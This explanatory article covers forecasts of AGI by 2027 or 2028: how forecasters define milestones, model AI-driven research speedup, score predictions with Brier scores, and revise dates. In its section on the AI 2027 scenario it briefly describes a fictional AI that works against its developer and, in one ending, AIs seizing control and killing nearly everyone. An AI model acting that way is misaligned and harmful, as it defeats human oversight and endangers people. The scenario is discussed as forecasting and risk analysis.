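# Belief in AGI by 2027 or 2028 and How It Changes People's Plans

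## What people mean by AGI in 2027 or 2028

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that humans do. Definitions differ over how much of that work counts and how well the AI must do it. Researchers use "timeline" to mean a person's estimate of when AGI or a related milestone will arrive, and a short timeline puts it within a few years. Since 2024, some AI researchers, company leaders and forecasters have given 2027 or 2028 as their estimate, and some of them have changed their work and finances accordingly.

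Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made an early and much-discussed public case for AGI by 2027. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He says it was because he asked outside experts to comment on a safety document, The New Atlantis reported in *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. In June he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays, and launched an investment fund for AGI alongside it, so he has a financial stake in the subject.

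Aschenbrenner argues for the date in the first essay, *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024). He likens GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, to a preschooler, and GPT-4, released in 2023, to a smart high-school student. Over those four years "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms, grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The date is 2027 because that is four years after GPT-4, and he expected effective compute to grow by another 3 to 6 orders of magnitude by the end of that year, with a best guess of about 5, or a factor of 100,000. He also expected developers to give the models memory, tools and time to think, which would turn a chatbot into something like a remote colleague.

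The trend in computing inputs is solid, but the assumption that a second jump of the same size would take a model from high-school student to working AI researcher is weaker. The school ages are a loose analogy, and Aschenbrenner himself calls such comparisons "difficult and flawed". He also allowed for large error bars, because training data might run out or the trends might break. Trent Kannegieter replied in *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024) that the case for imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

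By November 2026, some forecasters, AI safety researchers and laboratory staff believed AGI would arrive by 2027 or 2028. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November that they all expected AI able to replace human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. They belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group run by Daniel Kokotajlo and best known for the scenario *AI 2027*. The biggest influence on their forecast was a study by METR, a research nonprofit, of how much AI was speeding up work at the AI company Anthropic. Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, forecast "broadly superhuman AI" for the end of 2027. He called this a personal forecast, according to People Matters, in *Anthropic researcher warns superhuman AI could make humans permanently unemployable by 2027*. Mother Jones, in *The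 AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), reported that the consensus in that community still put the most extreme risks a few years away rather than a few months.

### Three claims that travel together

A person who says "AGI by 2028" often means two predictions and a rule for planning. The predictions are that AGI or something like it will arrive by about 2028, and that it will come that soon because AI will take over the research that produces better AI. The rule is that work matters only if it produces results before that date. Some people accept only one or two of these ideas.

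In his essay, Aschenbrenner gets his 2027 date for AGI by extending existing trends in computing power and algorithms. The date doesn't depend on automated research, which he expects to turn AGI into superintelligence afterwards. Someone who thought a lack of chips would stall automated research could still accept his date.

People can take the mechanism seriously and still expect a later date. *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, presents a forecasting model built around the automation of AI research. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, still thought coding was only as likely as not to be fully automated by mid-2032. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. In *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he gave it a 25% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034, as of June 2026. He says self-improving AI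 could bring the date forward, but calls it one of the biggest blank spots in his thinking.

The planning rule does not follow even from the other two claims together, partly because the timing is uncertain. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, wrote in November 2026 that AI able to take over AI research had a somewhat less than even chance of arriving in 2027. He faulted plans that assume it will arrive later, and equally faulted plans that depend entirely on its arriving in 2027 and have no fallback if it doesn't.

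The other reason is that ordinary work could continue for years after AGI exists. Alexander distinguishes between when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and when it actually does at least half of them, and he gives an even chance that the gap lasts ten years or more. On those numbers, AGI in 2027 would still leave enough time for many ordinary careers and projects to be worthwhile. But he also gives an even chance that within four years of AGI, AI will be obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. So someone who hopes to influence how such systems get built has a much nearer deadline than someone training as a dentist.

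### The milestones, in order

Forecasters who want others to be able to check their dates need a more exact term than "AGI". The AI Futures Project has mostly dropped the word because people define it so differently, and instead forecasts a series of milestones. The plain meanings below follow the group's 2026 posts, including *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the tests come from its December 2025 model.

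| Milestone | Plain meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | An AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Working alone, on 5% of the company's computing power, the AI codes as productively as the human coders would without AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely only on automated researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI | The AI passes the AC test and, on 1% of the computing power, matches a staff whose every member has the research taste of the best one |
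| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI could automate all white-collar work | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, the AI can fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | AI is much better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task | The AI does those jobs at a level twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional |

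"Research taste" in the second row means skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. There are two milestones inside the AI company because people may still have to decide which experiments are worth running even when an Automated Coder can build any of them quickly.

Two forecasters who name different years may therefore agree about when each milestone will arrive. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 60% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within three years, which leaves 40% for a longer wait. If one newspaper quotes a forecaster's date for automated coding and another quotes his date for superintelligence, the dates can be many years apart even though he hasn't changed his mind. In their November 2026 forecast, Lifland and colleagues thought a Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027, but their chances for TED-AI before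 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%, depending on the forecaster.

Definitions of the looser term "AGI" differ by at least as much. Aschenbrenner means AI that could fully do the job of an AI researcher or engineer, which is close to a SAR. Alexander's threshold of 90% of knowledge-work jobs is closer to TED-AI. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics gave median dates 69 years apart for two descriptions that sound nearly equivalent. The median was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation.

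These milestones all concern what an AI system can do, but some people are forecasting something else. Mowshowitz lists several other timelines, including the time until AI has a given effect on the physical world and the time until human decisions can no longer change how things turn out. Predicting when a laboratory will have a system doesn't establish when either of these will happen.

### How AI could speed up its own development

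Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI helps to build a better AI, which then gives more help with the next one. Better AI makes research faster, but each further improvement takes more research because the easy ideas have already been found. Whether the process speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is stronger. Suppose that AI has fully taken over research at a company, and that the company needs 12 months to double the factor by which AI speeds up that research. If each later doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, the first five take 12, 8.4, 5.9, 4.1 and 2.9 months, or less than three years in total. Doublings would keep getting faster until the process reached some physical limit, and however many there were, they would never take more than 40 months in total (12 divided by 0.3). People call this case an intelligence explosion. If each doubling instead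 takes 1.2 times as long as the one before, the first five take 12, 14.4, 17.3, 20.7 and 24.9 months, or more than seven years in total, and the process keeps slowing.

The 12 months are invented, but the two ratios come from the AI Futures Project. Its model for *AI 2027* used a ratio of about 0.7. In the December 2025 model, with Lifland's settings, the middle estimate was 1.2, and the ratio fell below 1 in 38% of simulations. Those figures count only improvements in research taste, not new chips. A company that keeps buying chips moves faster than they imply, so a ratio above 1 does not mean that progress stops. Chips also limit progress, because researchers, human or automated, have to test their ideas. Once they write code faster than the company can run experiments, faster coding adds little. Nobody has observed a company with fully automated research, so the ratio is a guess informed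 by data on earlier systems, and a small change in it can determine whether progress accelerates sharply or tapers off.

Self-improvement can have effects well before full automation. METR's November 2026 study was about partial help from AI at a company that still employed human researchers. Luisa Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that if each model arrives sooner than the last, developers have less time to check its safety before it starts helping to build its successor.

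### Most likely year, median year and conditions

A forecast of this kind assigns probabilities to different years, and a headline usually reports one number from it. Here is an invented forecast, made at the end of 2026, for when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive if nobody deliberately slows development.

| Year of arrival | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 14% | 34% |
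| 2029 | 11% | 45% |
| 2030 | 9% | 54% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 74% |
| 2036–2050 | 16% | 90% |
| After 2050, or never | 10% | 100% |

The mode, the single most likely year, is 2027. The median, the year in which the running total of probability passes 50%, is 2030. The forecaster can truthfully say both that 2027 is the most likely year and that there is an 80% chance AGI won't arrive in 2027. The mode and median differ because the distribution is lopsided. AGI cannot arrive in the past, so the early side is short, while the late side extends for decades.

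Real forecasts have this shape. In December 2025, Lifland gave full automation of coding a 10% chance of happening before the middle of 2027, a 50% chance before the middle of 2032 and a 90% chance only by 2085. Aschenbrenner gives a reason to expect this shape. Spending on AI is growing at a rate that cannot last, since a company can go from million-dollar to hundred-billion-dollar projects only once. Effective compute is therefore growing unusually fast in the 2020s and will grow slowly after the early 2030s. He concludes that if AGI needs some unknown amount of effective compute, it either comes fairly soon or may be a long way off.

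Some news reports have already confused the mode of a forecast with its median. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) set the scenario in *AI 2027* in what was then their modal, or most likely, year, and they later added a note that their medians had been somewhat longer. When the group published its new model, several newspapers reported a large delay. According to the AI Futures Project's correction, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared the old most likely year with a new median-based figure. The same mistake could make a forecaster with the invented table above seem to have moved from 2027 to 2030 when the forecast had not changed.

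The words "if nobody deliberately slows development" make the table a conditional forecast, meaning it applies only if that condition is met. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of asking how a Democratic win in the next election would affect the chance of a stock-market crash. To turn a conditional forecast into an overall one, a person also needs a probability for the condition. Suppose the same forecaster sees a 25% chance of a slowdown and thinks a slowdown would rule out AGI before 2031. The chance of AGI arriving in 2027 then drops from 20% to 15% (three quarters of 20%), and the chance of it arriving by the end of 2030 from 54% to about 40%. The median moves to the early or middle 2030s, even though the forecaster's view of the technology hasn't changed.

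The November 2026 forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 depends on this condition, and the same post called for a pause. A reader who expects governments or companies to act on that call could accept all the forecast's numbers and still plan for a later date. If a slowdown does come, what happens by the end of 2027 will not show whether the forecast was right.

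## Specific forecasts and vague claims

People can judge a forecast only if the forecaster made it specific beforehand. The forecaster has to define the event exactly enough that people who disagree about AI would still agree on whether it had happened, and give a date, a probability and any conditions, such as nobody deliberately slowing development. The forecaster also has to say what evidence will count and who will judge it. Settling a forecast is harder for AI than for elections, because a company could build a system and keep it secret for months.

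### Scoring two forecasters

Forecasters often compare their predictions using the Brier score. For a single event the score is (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For N forecasts it is the average of the squared errors:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who is certain and wrong scores 1. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

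Suppose two forecasters disagree about whether a Superhuman AI Researcher will exist by the end of 2027.

| Forecast | Score if it exists by then | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 | (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 |
| 30% | (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |

Squaring the errors gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If the second forecaster believes 30% and says 30%, she can expect a score of 0.21 (0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09). If she believes 30% but says 80% to get attention, she can expect a worse score of 0.46.

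One result is weak evidence of who is the better forecaster. If an event's true chance is 30%, then three times in ten a forecaster who said 80% will look more accurate than one who said 30%. Weather forecasters can build a record over thousands of days, but AGI can first arrive only once, so people who forecast it have to build their records from smaller, earlier predictions.

Nobody can score the claim that "AGI is coming soon" because it doesn't include a probability to compare with the outcome. It also doesn't define AGI, so nobody can establish that the claim has come true. Nobody can show that it was false either, because it has no deadline, and if AGI hasn't arrived by 2030, the speaker can say that 2035 is still soon.

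Adding a date to a forecast doesn't make it testable if the event is vague. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on 1 December 2026 that by the end of 2027 "what we expect AI to do will just have totally changed", according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance': OpenAI's Sam Altman* (2026). The deadline is clear, but it's hard to imagine what evidence would distinguish a total change in expectations from a large one.

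### What company leaders have said

Altman has also made claims that are easier to check. In August 2026 he told TIME that OpenAI would have a system he considered AGI before the end of the year, according to Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026). This prediction has a deadline, but Altman himself would judge whether it came true. OpenAI's definition of AGI doesn't provide a clear test either, because the company has used more than one. Infobae gives it as highly autonomous AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, while Pulse Nigeria's *Sam Altman's predictions on how the world might change with AI* (2025) gives it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A model could plausibly meet one of these definitions and not the other.

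Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, estimated in the same TIME article that the company had come about 80% of the way to AGI. This is an estimate of progress, not a probability. Nobody has defined the scale, and the last 20% could take a few months or many years. In February 2026, Altman said that much of the world's intellectual capacity could be in data centres by the end of 2028, according to Евроком's *Сам Алтман* (2026), a Bulgarian report. There is no agreed way to measure that share either.

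Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has come much closer to giving a full forecast, with a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028. The Decoder's December 2025 article *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* explains that he means an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He also proposed a test for whether a system qualifies. It would have to pass a comprehensive set of such tasks, and then teams of people with full access to its workings would spend months looking for weak points. It would count as AGI only if they found none.

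Legg first published this forecast on his blog in late 2011, on the condition that nothing crazy happens, such as a nuclear war, according to IT之家's *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI*, a Chinese report from 2023. He was still "comfortable" with it in September 2026, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. He also called it premature to say that AGI had already arrived, a claim executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had recently made.

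Legg's forecast is still somewhat vague. "By 2028" could mean before the year starts or before it ends, and the 2023 report describes the event as human-level AI, which may not be the same as minimal AGI. Because Legg gives a probability of exactly 50%, he will score 0.25 whatever happens. That score would beat those of people who were confident and wrong, but the result alone can't show that he was right.

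Demis Hassabis, another co-founder of DeepMind and now its chair, has moved his estimate in both directions. In January 2025 he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis* (2025), that AGI was "probably three to five years away", or 2028 to 2030. On 4 December 2025 he said "5 to 10 years away", or 2030 to 2035, and guessed that AGI would need one or two more big breakthroughs, according to Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025). By May 2026 he expected it around 2030 and thought 2029 was possible, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). Most recently, a WSJ Magazine profile of October 2026, Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, reported that he expected AGI "within two to three years".

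Demis Hassabis's new range fits inside the one he gave in January 2025, although a comparison of only the December 2025 and October 2026 headlines would suggest that his date had moved two to six years closer in ten months. The "2028 or 2029" in many headlines isn't his wording. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) got those years by adding two to three years to October 2026, while Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) presented them as his estimate. The profile's quotes from him are "It's soon" and "I'm updating nearer and nearer".

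His definition of AGI is demanding. At Davos in January 2026, he said it must have all human cognitive capabilities, including the ability to come up with a new theory of physics or a new genre of art, as well as physical skill. He has also proposed an "Einstein test", in which a system trained only on knowledge available up to 1911 would have to derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Passing would be impressive evidence, but the test is an awkward way to settle a forecast, because a failure might show only that too little text survives from before 1911, and a pass wouldn't demonstrate artistic originality or physical skill. He gave no probability with any of these estimates, so they can't be scored for accuracy.

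Hassabis's definition is close to what Legg calls full AGI, which covers the entire range of human cognition. Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, or between 2031 and 2034 if minimal AGI arrives in 2028. Headlines link both men to 2028, but the two seem to disagree by several years about when the same kind of system will exist.

Sceptics have to meet the same standard. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, accepts the Davos definition and writes "We won't see AGI this decade". His forecast has an event and a deadline, and its unqualified wording implies a probability near zero. If AGI on that definition arrives by 2030, his Brier score will be close to 1. In *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, Marcus also ruled out AGI "in 2026 (or 7)" and counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct.

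### "AGI 2027"

The investor Nathan Benaich publishes the annual State of AI Report, which makes predictions for the coming year and grades the previous year's. The 2026 edition makes nine predictions. One reads, in full, "AGI 2027," and State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) gives no definition or probability for it. Others are much easier to check, such as the prediction that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a dispute rule assigning liability for purchases made by AI agents.

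In the Korean commentary *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, Lee (2026) points out that other groups define AGI before they name a year. The LEAP panel of experts and superforecasters, for example, specifies both how well the AI must perform against top professionals and how much it may cost compared with a person. One prediction on Benaich's own list could substitute for a definition of AGI. He predicts that an autonomous AI team that sets its own agenda will beat human-led research on AI models, given equal time and computing power. This is close to the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone, and a contest could settle it.

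Since 2018 the report has graded 69 predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. Keeping a public scorecard is better than what most commentators do. But without probabilities, a hit rate depends on how bold the predictions were, and a cautious author could reach 100% by predicting the obvious. The grading also takes judgement. Benaich predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake the American-dominated frontier on a major leaderboard, and he counted this as a hit because a Chinese model led one leaderboard for web development, though he noted that this was not overall supremacy. Predictions about "AGI" will leave the grader far more room for judgement.

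### Anthropic's "powerful AI" as a test case

In March 2025 Anthropic published its recommendations for the US government's AI plan and wrote "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tried to turn this into something testable in late 2025, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*

Greenblatt first had to decide what probability Anthropic's prediction implied. "We expect" suggests better than even odds, but in the document it actually submitted, Anthropic wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had been more cautious in the essay Anthropic cited, writing that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 or could take much longer. Yet Anthropic also told the government that the technology "will be built during this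 Administration", which ends in January 2029, and Greenblatt took that to imply a chance of perhaps 80% by then. He decided to treat the prediction as a 50% chance by early 2027.

The definition was clearer. Amodei describes AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work alone on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks. Its developer could run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Greenblatt inferred that such a system should be able to do three things:

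- carry out AI research and development with virtually no human help, at least about as fast as humans would
- do virtually all the remote scientific research and development at any given company or laboratory, in most relevant fields
- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely

He didn't require AI to take over all this work at once, since there might not be enough chips. He would treat the prediction as clearly false if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously couldn't do any of the three. He thought the first was the easiest to judge, at least for people inside AI companies. Under his rule, the prediction would be neither clearly false nor fully true if AI could do all AI research but not most office jobs.

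Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. His Brier score, where lower is better, will be 0.0036 if it doesn't arrive by then and 0.88 if it does. Anthropic's assumed 50% will score 0.25 either way. Greenblatt's forecast has the better expected score if the true chance is below 28%.

He also wanted evidence before the deadline, so he worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027. He took the timeline in *AI 2027*, compressed it to about 60% of its length, and got these checkpoints:

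| Date | What AI at the leading company should be able to do |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Speed up research engineers 1.8 times; usually complete tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Speed them up almost 3 times; usually complete two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | Speed them up about 5 times; usually complete tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | Do virtually all research engineering |
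| February 2027 | Do virtually all AI research and development |

Greenblatt expected the end of 2026 to look roughly like the March 2026 row, mainly because existing trends pointed to slower progress. He also thought faster engineering would have a limited effect on research as a whole, because making engineers ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. He gave some weight to the opposing argument that AI had gone from barely being able to do software work on its own to being fairly good at it within 18 months, so another 18 months might be enough. But he said that even if the June checkpoint were met, he would raise his estimate only to about 15%.

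The prediction was still open in early December 2026, though most of "late 2026" had passed. Benaich (2026) had written in October, in *The State of AI Report 2026*, that sustained, fully autonomous self-improvement "remains to be demonstrated". By Anthropic's internal index, its AI model Claude led 26% of the company's measured research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. This was far from full automation, and researchers set the tasks and supervised. After the METR study, Lifland and colleagues forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher for 2027, which would pass the first of Greenblatt's three tests but might arrive after July. Greenblatt's 6% predates all of this evidence, so it shouldn't be read as his current view.

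### Amodei's prediction about code

Greenblatt also looked for earlier predictions that could show whether Anthropic was on track, and found only one. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve. That put the 90% mark between June and September 2025 and "essentially all" around March 2026.

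Greenblatt concluded that the 90% prediction had not come true on time, although he called the situation somewhat complicated. AI was probably writing a majority of the code that Anthropic's engineers committed. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding product Claude Code, said that AI was generating "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). His statement suggests that the second part of the prediction came true on schedule, but it's a round figure from the head of the product and covers only one company. Amodei's quoted words don't specify whether "the code" meant Anthropic's or everyone's. He also said only that AI "may" be writing essentially all of it, so no result could prove him wrong.

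The share of code that AI writes is also a limited measure of how much it speeds up work. When AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code in 2025, employees reported that it made them only 20% to 40% faster. An engineer who spends the day directing an AI and correcting its work may write no code and still not finish much sooner. So even if the prediction had come true in full, it would have been weak evidence that powerful AI was a year away.

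In January 2026 Amodei said at Davos that the industry was six to twelve months from AI handling most software engineering from start to finish. The twelve months end in January 2027, but anyone checking the forecast would still need to decide what "most" means and which companies count.

### Do exact dates help?

The best argument for exact predictions is that forecasters can find out how wrong they were. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared AI 2027's numbers for 2025 with events and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they added that newer data suggested about 75%. The 65% came from averaging over categories of prediction, while counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They published both methods, so readers can disagree with their choice. If the scenario had contained no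 numbers, they could not have measured the gap and would have had less reason to revise their dates.

The drawback of a specific forecast is that readers remember the date and forget the uncertainty around it. *AI 2027* described the year its authors then considered most likely, but Observer called 2027 the "prophesied AGI moment". A Hong Kong article, etnet's *2027年AI從「人類的輔助工具」蛻變為「自主決策的實體」*, distorted Benaich's two words more. Its writer added both a definition and a high level of confidence, turning them into a prediction that AI surpassing broad human intelligence would arrive in 2027.

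On thezvi in November 2026, Mowshowitz predicted that some people will make the same mistake if 2027 turns out fairly normal, and will call everyone who took a 2027 date seriously "discredited". He thinks those forecasters should lose some credibility, but only about as much as the election forecaster Nate Silver would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won in 2016. Silver had given Donald Trump a real chance when others put Clinton at 99%. Mowshowitz adds that half of events will arrive later than even a well-calibrated forecaster's median, and most will arrive later than the earliest date the forecaster ever gave as a median.

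This is right, but it applies only to people who gave their probabilities in advance. Someone who said "we expect" and later explains that this meant one chance in four shouldn't get the same credit, because listeners had no reason to interpret it that way. Greenblatt thought that if Anthropic's prediction fails, the people who made it should say so and change their minds, even though one failed prediction made with 50% confidence is weak evidence against them.

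Company leaders' forecasts are harder to judge because leaders have commercial reasons to say that AGI is near. Altman needs investors to keep paying for chips, and in February 2025 he wrote that he saw "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future". Benaich has a commercial interest too, because he invests in AI companies. Leaders may also want to influence policy. Tom's Guide reported that Hassabis has acknowledged using some urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AGI more seriously. These incentives don't show that the leaders' dates are wrong, and leaders don't always say what would help them commercially. During 2025, Hassabis moved his estimate to a later date while Google was competing hard to sell its models, and he said at Davos that AGI shouldn't become "a marketing term".

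Leaders also know things that outsiders don't. In August 2026 Altman could show TIME a group of 16 AI agents working on a research-level mathematics problem, running on models OpenAI was still developing. This access should make a leader's predictions for the next few months more accurate than an outsider's. It helps less with a date two years off, which depends on research nobody has done yet. Greenblatt wrote in late 2025 that he knew of nobody at Anthropic with timelines as short as those of Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark, although he thought many of their colleagues expected only somewhat longer. If inside information had been the main reason for the early date, more colleagues with the same information should have agreed.

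## Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts and how they changed

Daniel Kokotajlo has published dated predictions about AI since 2021, so he has a longer record to check than most people who expect AGI soon. He has also moved his dates several times, both later and earlier, and has usually explained why.

### "What 2026 Looks Like"

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, Kokotajlo wrote a blog post, "What 2026 Looks Like", that forecast the next five years of AI year by year. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that language models of the time could barely hold a conversation, and that a user had to work hard to make one add single-digit numbers correctly more than half the time. He thought a reader who missed the post's date could mistake it for a somewhat garbled history of the years since.

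Alexander lists three errors in Kokotajlo's forecasts. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to first beat humans at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't happen.

This is an impressive result for 2021, but Alexander was not a neutral judge, since he was helping Kokotajlo with the sequel when he reviewed the post. The post was a story without probabilities, so nobody can give it a Brier score, and it stopped at 2026. It shows that Kokotajlo could foresee roughly how language models would improve while humans did the research, but his later dates depend mostly on AI speeding up that research.

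OpenAI hired him about a year after the post. He couldn't speculate freely in public while he worked there, and he never published the continuation he had promised, covering 2027 and beyond. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write it.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In the story, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research substantially, and each generation helps to build the next. AI passes the human level around the middle of 2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. The US government pays attention from early 2027 and draws the leading company, the fictional OpenBrain, into a relationship like a defence contractor's. China steals the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained AI, and stays almost level.

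In late 2027 the company finds evidence that its best AI is working against it, and the story splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the company keeps going because China is so close behind, and the AIs end up in control and eventually kill nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the company stops using that AI and builds successors whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, though a small group of people holds enormous power.

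A scenario has to choose one version of every event, even when that version is unlikely. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled that he and his coauthors gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals their fictional AIs acquire, because an AI's exact goals are so hard to predict. One implausible detail is therefore a weak argument against the scenario's date.

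The authors' median forecasts were somewhat later than 2027, and writing a scenario one step at a time tends to produce an early date. Suppose a project has ten steps. Each most often takes two months, but delays bring the average to three. A scenario that gives every step its most likely length ends after 20 months, while the average project takes 30. Early finishes don't offset the delays, because a two-month step can overrun by a year but can finish at most two months early.

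### The 2025 critique

The authors also published a model forecasting when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, a milestone similar to the Automated Coder but somewhat more demanding. The forecasting company FutureSearch contributed its own estimate, with a median in the early 2030s. The model's median was December 2028, but Lifland's own was 2030 because he expected that the model had flaws he hadn't found. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) report that by August 2026 he thought 2030 looked closer to the truth.

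In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous blogger with a background in computational physics, criticized the model at length. He objected mainly to how it extended the trend in time horizons, the length of task that an AI can complete. In many of the simulations, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before, which makes the horizon infinite by a fixed date.

If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the total can never exceed 50 months (5 divided by 0.1). The starting point then hardly matters. Going from a horizon of one hour to 2,000 hours, about a working year, takes 11 doublings and 34 months. Starting from one second takes 23 doublings but only 46 months. A starting horizon 3,600 times shorter therefore adds only about a year, whereas it would add about five years if every doubling took five months.

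titotal also pointed out that several different curves fit the few available data points about equally well and lead to very different dates. He concluded that the model's mathematics gave an appearance of rigour to what was really a guess about the shape of the curve.

Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and corrected the model. He defended the accelerating curve on the grounds that a sufficiently capable AI could do tasks of any length a human can, so the horizon must eventually become effectively infinite, and a steady exponential never does. This is a good argument that the curve must bend eventually, but it doesn't show when it will bend or justify 10%, and the forecast date depends on both. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* lists "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons: it is unclear what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite number would do, and reasonable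 people disagree so much about the curve that their predictions differ vastly.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project replaced the old model in December 2025. The AI Futures Model simulates the leading AI company over time. The main inputs are how fast the company's computing power and human workforce will grow. At each point the calculation goes through these steps:

1. It adds the work of AI agents to that of human programmers to get the company's total coding labour.
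2. Coding labour and the chips available for experiments determine how much experimenting the company can do. More coders with the same chips help less and less.
3. Research taste determines how much the company learns from them. The result is better algorithms, though each further improvement takes more effort.
4. Better algorithms and more computing power for training together give effective compute.
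5. With more effective compute, AI can do a larger share of the coding and has better taste, which raises the totals in the first and third steps.

The August 2026 version added a delay to this loop, because a better algorithm doesn't help until the company has trained a new model with it. This change made very fast takeoffs less likely. The authors had overlooked the delay in every earlier version, and they say there may be other omissions like it.

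The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve. The curve's ceiling is slightly above 100%, because with a ceiling of exactly 100% there would always be some important task that humans did better. With the higher ceiling, AI can do every coding task at some finite level of effective compute. That level defines the Automated Coder (AC), and the forecast date depends most on where it is set.

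Until August the authors used time horizons: they chose the length of task that an AC should complete with 80% reliability, then calculated when the trend would reach it. The new version adds two other methods. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks. They guess how much revenue a company would have when it first built an AC, then find the matching ECI score. Revenue is an indirect measure of coding ability because it also depends on prices and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers.

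The forecasters' preferred method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They estimate the current uplift and how fast it is growing, then fit the S-shaped curve to those estimates. Each forecaster weights the three methods differently and combines the results.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave almost the same date. He hadn't calculated the results in advance, and he took the agreement as a reason for somewhat more confidence. It's a fairly weak reason, because one person chose all the settings with the same general view of AI in mind, and the authors acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing opinions.

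### Calculating the date from uplift

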